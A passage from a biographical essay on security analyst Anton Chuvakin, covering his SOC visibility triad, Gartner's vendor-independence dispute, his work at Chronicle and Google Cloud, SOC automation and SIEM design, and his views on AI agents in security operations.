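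No single source would give a full account of the intruder who guessed jsmith's password. The logs contain the failed attempts and the successful login to the database server db03. Captured traffic would show how much data then left db03 and where it went, though encryption might hide the contents. EDR on the computer at 10.0.8.21 would show which program made the guesses and how that program got there. If the intruder then deleted the logs on db03, the captured traffic would survive because it is stored on another machine.

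Others had similar ideas. Scott Crawford, an analyst at another firm, had told Dark Reading in 2013 that a company without endpoint data had a stool with one short leg. But Chuvakin's version became popular, particularly with vendors of network monitoring, whose products it made one of three essentials. *Three Cornerstones of the SOC Nuclear Triad* (2019), from one such vendor, Vectra AI, credited the March 2019 report by Barros, Chuvakin and Belak with introducing the idea, though the blog post had appeared three and a half years earlier.

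Chuvakin has revised the model twice since leaving Gartner, both times while working for Google, which sells log analysis. In *Back in 2015, while working on a Gartner SOC paper, I coined* (2020, republished by Security Boulevard), he kept the three sources but said he might now choose EDR before logs. He thought network data mattered much less for companies that mostly rent finished software over the internet. In systems built for the cloud, he thought endpoint data also mattered less and logs became the main source. He said one of the most effective criticisms of the triad was that it lacked application data, which records what happens inside a program.

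Five years later he accepted that criticism. In *SOC Visibility Triad is Now A Quad*, Chuvakin (2025) added application visibility as a fourth source, arguing that endpoint and network tools reveal little about a program's internal workings or business logic. He rejected cloud because it is a place to monitor rather than a means of monitoring. He gave identity (data on who logs in to what) only "a weak NO", mainly because most of that data already arrives in logs.

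This last distinction is weak because much application data also arrives in logs. Chuvakin raised the point himself ("Is it just logs? Is it, though?") but did not answer it. He also admitted that many SOCs were not ready for the fourth source. Within weeks, however, McCann and Simon (2025) were promoting the new version in *The SOC Visibility Quad*, published on the website of Oligo, an application security company.

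### Vendors' money

In his farewell post, Chuvakin mentioned an "unwritten policy of not mentioning vendors on my blog". The policy can't have covered the whole period, since he mentioned many vendors in the 2013 naming post. By the 2015 triad post, he was naming only free tools and saying there were "A LOT" of commercial ones.

Analyst firms sell services to the vendors they judge, so their fairness is open to question even when an analyst keeps vendors off a blog. Rich (2013), a former Gartner analyst, wrote in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* that vendors could not buy a better place in a Magic Quadrant, Gartner's chart of the vendors in a market. But he said paying clients got longer and more frequent calls and could book whole days with an analyst, which might subtly influence the analyst over time. He also said that analysts' pay did not depend on what vendors spent.

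The Connecticut court gave a different account, writing that Gartner judged analysts partly on the revenue they brought in, including from consulting. NetScout, a network monitoring vendor, had sued because the 2014 Magic Quadrant placed it among the "challengers" and not the "leaders", and alleged that Gartner rewarded vendors who bought consulting. The court was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so it took the evidence in the light most favorable to NetScout.

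The timing of NetScout's downgrade looked bad. On December 2, 2013, NetScout was among the leaders in a draft. The next day it declined a day of paid consulting, and by December 5, after an analyst had "tweaked some of the weightings", it was a challenger. But on December 4 the same analyst still argued that NetScout should be a leader or on the line, and NetScout's own expert could not conclude that ratings followed spending.

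NetScout lost. The court held that the ratings were opinions, so NetScout could not sue over them as false statements of fact, and that NetScout had too little evidence of a pay-to-play scheme. NetScout knew the total amounts other vendors had paid, but the trial court had refused it further evidence about Gartner's dealings with them. Gartner (2020) therefore overstated the result when it said the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research".

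Gartner's general reply is that the "vast majority" of its revenue comes from users of technology rather than vendors, as stated in its *Independence and Objectivity*. The same document bars analysts from owning stock in companies they cover or sitting on the boards of companies in the industry. DiPerna (2019), in *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?*, added that any vendor could brief analysts free of charge, and that analysts had held more than 12,000 such briefings in 2018. These rules address bribery and personal investments better than they address the advantage of extra access that Rich described.

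None of this evidence concerns Chuvakin's own research. However, he came to Gartner from consulting for several SIEM vendors, and he asked vendors about the name ETDR before announcing it. Readers of his papers had reason to keep both facts in mind, but neither is evidence that he favored anyone.

### The farewell and the lost blog

Chuvakin published his last Gartner post on June 6, 2019. He called the job the best he had ever had, "by a wide margin", and said he was leaving for "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Following his policy, he didn't name his new employer, the security company Chronicle, and referred readers to LinkedIn.

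Chuvakin says that Gartner removed all its blogs, including his, in late 2023, but he gives no reason. In *Where did I go?*, Gartner analyst Leong (2026) wrote that she had stopped posting on her personal blog two years earlier because her employer had changed its social media rules, presumably because generative AI consumes so much content. This may or may not explain why Gartner removed its blogs.

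Chuvakin recovered some of his posts from the Internet Archive and put them on his old personal blog under their original dates, many with a notice explaining where they came from. The notice on the 2013 naming post ends: "This one reminds the world that I invented the term EDR :-)".

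## Chronicle, Google Cloud and the podcast, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019, Chuvakin joined Chronicle, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He says he is "fundamentally allergic to large companies", and Chronicle felt like a startup to him. On June 27, three weeks after Chuvakin's farewell post, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, announced that Chronicle would join his division, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet to fold its Chronicle security spinoff into Google Cloud* (2019). VirusTotal (2019), a malware analysis service that had moved to Chronicle the year before, posted the same news that day.

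Chronicle's chief executive, Stephen Gillett, said customers had asked to use the two companies' products together, according to NDTV. He expected the integration to take until the fall. Chuvakin's biographies describe the move as a July acquisition, but Alphabet already owned both businesses.

### What Chronicle sold, and why employees complained

Chronicle began in 2016 as a secret project at X, Alphabet's research lab. In March 2019 it launched its first product, Backstory. *Alphabet’s Cybersecurity Division Unveils Its First Product, a Real-Time Security Management Service* (Kelleher, 2019) classed Backstory as a SIEM. Customers sent their logs and other security data to Google's infrastructure and searched them there. In *Chronicle: One Year Later* (2020), republished by Security Boulevard, Chuvakin said a search took a quarter of a second, and Chronicle kept data for a year and charged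 by the number of users.

At Gartner, Chuvakin had advised companies to send a SIEM only the logs they knew how to use, partly because of the cost. Chronicle charged per user, so customers paid no more for sending extra logs. It had also added YARA-L, a language for writing detection rules that work on logs, endpoint data and network traffic, the three sources in his SOC visibility triad.

Chuvakin first saw the product shortly before the launch and called it "love at first sight". Gartner clients then asked about Chronicle for months, and he joined it in June. He doesn't say when he started discussing a job there, so it is unclear whether he was still advising clients on Chronicle then.

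Many Chronicle employees learned of the merger the day it was announced. Later that year, Vice's *Chronicle Is Dead and Google Killed It* drew on interviews with five anonymous current and former employees. Gillett had promised a company that was "distinctly not Google", and some felt betrayed. They also complained that Chronicle no longer had a real product plan, and that people who had accepted startup pay did not get Google's salaries and stock after the merger. Gillett had moved to another job at Google, the chief security officer had left, and the chief technology officer was leaving.

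Gillett's statement that "we have zero employee issues" was plainly wrong, and the executives' departures are hard to dismiss as signs of trouble. Chuvakin admitted in 2020 that "not everybody was happy" and that some code had probably gone unwritten. Still, five anonymous sources may not speak for the whole staff, and one of them was happy there and said the mission had become broader. Some of the trouble also predated the merger. One former employee said the excitement had lasted two weeks before Google's way of working slowed everything down. Google now sells the product as part of Google SecOps.

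### From solution strategy to the Office of the CISO

According to his Enterprisers Project biography, Chuvakin was Head of Solution Strategy at Chronicle. He kept nearly the same title at Google Cloud, then became a security adviser in its Office of the CISO, which advises customers and publishes security guidance, including a twice-monthly newsletter.

The date of his move to the Office of the CISO is uncertain. Chuvakin and Peacock's February 2021 launch announcement, *New Cloud Security Podcast by Google is here*, lists him as Head of Solutions Strategy in the text but as "Security Advisor, Office of the CISO" in the byline. Google seems to have updated the byline later, so its bylines are poor evidence for dates. Google Cloud's speaker page gives his title as Senior Staff Security Consultant, which is most likely current, since he was still signing posts from the Office of the CISO in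 May 2026.

### Toil in the SOC

His main argument of these years is that a SOC should borrow from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's method for running large services. Site reliability engineers keep a service running and write software to reduce the work of running it. Google's *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter of its book on SRE, opens with one engineer's rule that if a person has to touch the system during normal operations, "you have a bug".

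In *Kill SOC Toil, Do SOC Eng* (2021), republished by Security Boulevard, Chuvakin claimed that "100%" of a typical SOC analyst's daily work is toil. Toil is manual, repetitive work that a machine could do, that leaves no lasting improvement and that grows in step with the service. An analyst clears an alert, and the same alert comes back the next day. If attacks double, the SOC needs twice as many analysts.

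He advised SOCs to gradually reduce such work to half of their time and spend the other half on improvements, such as fixing a rule that produces useless alerts. Google's own engineers similarly aim to spend less than half their time on toil, Harvieux writes in *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles*.

Suppose that a SOC receives 30 alerts a day like the one about jsmith. An analyst needs ten minutes for each, mostly to find out whose computer the login came from and whether the user had just changed the password. An engineer spends 40 hours writing a script that makes both checks and closes the alert if the answers are harmless. The script closes 80 percent of the alerts and needs two hours of maintenance a week. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works like this:

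| Alerts a day | Hours a week by hand | Hours a week with the script | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| 60 | 70 | 16 | 54 |

The script saves as much time as it took to write in under two weeks, and about 1,300 hours in its first year. When the alerts double, the SOC needs seven more hours a week instead of 35.

Chuvakin went further and promised that a SOC "WILL achieve 10X effectiveness", but he gave no measurements. The script in the example, which closes 80 percent of alerts, lets analysts handle about five times as many. To handle ten times as many, they would need to close 90 percent of every type of alert by script, without closing the real attacks.

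The "10X" comes from *Autonomic Security Operations*, the 2021 Google paper in which Ghanizada and Chuvakin named the approach. They traced the SOC back to the network operations centers of the 1990s, where people watched screens for faults, and argued that hiring alone would never solve the shortage of security staff. They also expected SOCs to need people for the foreseeable future, because attackers keep changing their methods.

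That last point weakens Chuvakin's answer to one objection. Some analysts say that clearing alerts is the job, and that it is good if the company's systems are in "the same state" afterward. He replied that system administrators said the same about outages in the 1990s, and that site reliability engineers proved them wrong. But attackers, unlike failing disks, can study how they are detected and change their methods.

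### Automation and service-level objectives

In *Achieving Autonomic Security Operations*, Chuvakin and Ghanizada (2022) wrote that a fully automated SOC was "not possible today" and that some work, such as hunting for intruders who haven't triggered an alert, is manual by design. They valued automation not only because it saves time, but also because a script handles every case the same way, anyone can run it, and a mistake in it needs fixing only once.

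Automation also repeats a mistake every time it runs. They cited an example from the SRE book in which automation wiped many production systems at a large technology company. In a SOC, a script might cut off the database db03 because somebody has broken into it, without checking whether the company's shop can run without it. They recommended an explicit list of machines that automation may block. They also warned that scripts stop working when the tools around them change. A playbook (a prepared series of response steps) for a rare attack may go a year without a real test, so they suggested simulating the attack.

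A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how well a service should perform. Chuvakin applied the idea to security operations centers (SOCs) in *How to SLO Your SOC Right?* (2022), republished by Security Boulevard. A SOC might decide that an analyst should start on 95 percent of urgent alerts within 15 minutes. With 400 urgent alerts a month, it can start late on 20, an allowance that site reliability engineers call an error budget. If it starts late on 50, it should stop adding new detection rules and find out why. A target based on the number of alerts closed rewards analysts for closing them quickly, whether or not they understood them.

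### Few SOCs have Google's engineers

Unlike most companies, Google can assign software engineers to its SOC. The 2021 paper noted that an average organization has trouble attracting the best security people. In his April 2024 post *Baby ASO*, Chuvakin reported that the scale of the change scared many SOC teams, and that one prospective customer thought his organization could "evolve there in 200 years".

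He proposed a smaller program in response. If a SOC does only one thing, he wrote, it should bring the analysts who handle alerts closer to the engineers who write the rules, perhaps by having them swap jobs for a week or eat lunch together once a month. In *The Return of the Baby ASO* (2025), republished by Security Boulevard, he told team leaders to automate their analysts' three most repetitive tasks that week, with a simple Python script if necessary. He asked security chiefs to set aside 10 percent of the SOC's budget for engineering training.

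This is good practical advice, but it doesn't answer the objection. In the same 2025 post he conceded that the full model "remains largely unachievable by many" and that less radical changes had mostly failed to solve the problem. He had warned in 2024 that the small program "won't transform you". His position by then, more believable than the promise of 2021, was that Google's model works for organizations that can hire or train engineers, and that the others can expect a somewhat better SOC.

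### Decoupled SIEM

In November 2023, Chuvakin defined a decoupled SIEM as one that uses different vendors for storing logs and for finding attacks in them, in *Decoupled SIEM: Brilliant or Stupid?*, republished by Security Boulevard. He thought he had probably coined the term, though the design was old. He remembered having to swap an early product's installation CD for Oracle's database CD. Vendors abandoned that design because ordinary databases handled large volumes of logs badly, but cheap cloud storage has since revived it.

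One good argument for splitting the two is that a company can use a storage platform it already pays for and choose the best detection separately. Axoflow's *The End of the Monolithic SIEM* adds that log formats change without warning. If an update to web01 changes the wording of "Failed password for", the SIEM may miss the failures there and raise no alert. Axoflow would normalize the logs before they reach the SIEM, in a separate layer of the kind it sells. Someone still has to notice the new wording, but a single fix then works for every tool that receives the logs.

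Chuvakin took the other side in *Decoupled SIEM: Where I Think We Are Now?* in the fall of 2025. He also discussed federated search, which queries logs where they are stored instead of first copying them to one place. He wrote that both approaches had a place in the future of SIEM, but that the typical SIEM of 2027 would be about "90% centralized / 10% federated". He thought most customers would find the alternatives too messy and would miss having one vendor to hold responsible when something broke. AI agents would not change this, he argued, because an agent can't fetch logs that nobody saved.

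He did not dispute that some very large companies with many engineers run decoupled systems well. But he argued that a trend can grow tenfold, from 0.01 percent of companies to 0.1 percent, and still be an exception. These percentages were illustrative, and he gave no figures for the actual market. The argument about mess is stronger, because a single slow or incomplete store can defeat a rule like the one for jsmith.

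His conclusion also suits his employer, which sells an integrated SIEM. One of the product's engineers was the guest on *EP197 SIEM Decoupled or Not and Security Data Lakes*, an episode of his Google Cloud podcast, and the planned questions included why Google had not chosen a decoupled design.

### Writing about his employer's products

In *SIEM, Startups, and the Myth (Reality?) of IT Inertia*, a post republished by Security Boulevard, Chuvakin celebrated Google's "shiny Leaders placement" in Gartner's 2025 ranking of SIEM vendors. He disclosed that Google was his employer. When he commented on the 2011 ranking, four of the leaders had been his consulting clients.

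He also insisted that a vendor's position has "precisely zero" to do with what it pays Gartner. He wrote that some well-placed vendors had probably never paid anything, and that others had paid a fortune and failed to get in. He knows the process from the inside, and his examples, if correct, show that money does not guarantee a place. They don't rule out the subtler influence of paid access to analysts that the former Gartner analyst Rich described. Chuvakin allowed for "sad yet very rare exceptions" to the rule that the ranking reflects the market, but refused to discuss them.

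*Still Using That Legacy SIEM?* (Chuvakin, 2026), published on Google's community site in May, compares keeping an old SIEM to keeping a rotary phone because one has memorized the numbers. Chuvakin has urged companies to replace old SIEMs for years, and many of them probably should. But Google sells a possible replacement, so his advice may not be impartial.

### The Cloud Security Podcast by Google

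Chuvakin and Timothy Peacock, a Google Cloud product manager, started the podcast in February 2021 with three episodes of 20 to 25 minutes. The first was about confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer processes it. The second was about data security, and the third was about whether companies could let software fix cloud security problems without a person's approval. The hosts promised to question conventional wisdom and avoid "security theater", measures that look protective but achieve little. In most episodes they interview one guest, from Google or elsewhere, about a single subject.

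By December they had made 46 episodes. In *Cloud Security podcast by Google turns 46*, Chuvakin and Peacock (2021) listed the most popular themes as zero trust (checking every access request, even from inside the company network), detecting threats in the cloud, moving to the cloud safely, and data security.

The 250th episode came out on November 3, 2025. Its guest was Balazs Scheidler, the founder of Axoflow, and its title was a question about whether companies should stop collecting all their logs in one place, so Chuvakin did include the other side of the SIEM argument. In *250 Episodes of Cloud Security Podcast by Google* (2025), republished by Security Boulevard, he wrote that AI had become a central theme over the last 50 episodes. He had AI tools draft most of that post, "in all its sloppy glory", but later episode titles support the claim. Four of the eight episodes numbered 274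 to 281, from the spring of 2026, have AI or agents in their titles.

The most popular episodes were older ones. Excluding the first three episodes, the most popular was number 75, on how Google scales its own detection and response, and none of the top five was mainly about AI. Older episodes have had more time to collect listeners, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the audience wants now.

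### AI in the SOC

In May 2023 Chuvakin called himself "a motivated amateur learner in AI security". By 2025 he was writing regularly about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and what a SOC needs before it can use them. In *Simple to Ask: Is Your SOC AI Ready?*, a post of October 2025 republished by Security Boulevard, he compared most attempts to factories of the early 1900s that attached electric motors to their old shafts and pulleys. Productivity rose only when owners redesigned the factory. He named five conditions for an "AI-ready" SOC, which look like this for the jsmith alert:

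| Condition | What the SOC needs |
|---|---|
| Data | The agent can search the logs of all three machines and look up who uses 10.0.8.21 |
| Process | Written instructions cover when to disable an account, so that nobody has to ask a colleague |
| People | Analysts check the agent's work, and managers accept that it will sometimes be wrong |
| Technology | The agent can act through the SOC's tools without a person copying data between them |
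| Metrics | The SOC knows how long such alerts took before it had the agent |

Most of this would help a SOC without any AI, as he has acknowledged, and the list closely resembles his advice on toil.

Chuvakin wrote in October 2025 that a SOC needs executives who want to use AI to assist its people and not "kill off" their jobs. In his January 2026 follow-up, *Beyond “Is Your SOC AI Ready?” Plan the Journey!*, republished by Security Boulevard, he wrote more bluntly that the traditional role of the junior analysts who first sort and investigate alerts was "effectively dead", and that they should become supervisors who review and correct the AI agents' work. He still rejected the idea that a SOC would no longer need people. But he did not say how many supervisors it would need, and if one person can oversee the work of ten, the other nine may still lose their jobs.

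He also wanted security chiefs to approve an "AI error budget", a stated share of alerts that an agent may close wrongly. Agreeing on this before something goes wrong is sensible, but a single percentage can mislead. If one alert in a hundred is a real attack, an agent that closes every alert misses every attack but is wrong only 1 percent of the time, well within a budget of 5 percent. The SOC therefore needs a separate limit for missed attacks. Chuvakin suggested testing agents on 50 to 100 well-documented past incidents, which would expose such an agent but not one that misses one real attack in a thousand.

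His view of the market changed quickly. In the October 2025 post on Gartner's ranking, he wrote that AI did not yet drive purchases of SIEM software, but in May 2026 he called it "a practical requirement". By August he had apparently gone further on the analysts' work too, arguing that SOCs sort alerts by urgency only because they have too few people to investigate them all, so agents could make sorting unnecessary. The source is another blogger's summary of his post, lopes.id's *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (2026), but the argument follows from what he wrote in January.

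He has said less about securing AI systems themselves. In ClearTech Loop's *AI Only Works If Your Foundations Do*, he said he believes every large company already has shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without approval. The notes to a May 2026 episode of Google's podcast describe AI security as "not an island", which probably means a company can't protect an AI system separately from the data and accounts it uses.

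The most concrete safeguard in his own posts is from January 2026, when he proposed letting agents summarize logs and look up addresses but leaving decisions such as shutting down a production server to people. This limit would also prevent an attacker who gained control of the agent from using it to shut down the server. He told each SOC to decide for itself whether the person who trained an agent or the person who supervised it should answer for a break-in the agent misses.
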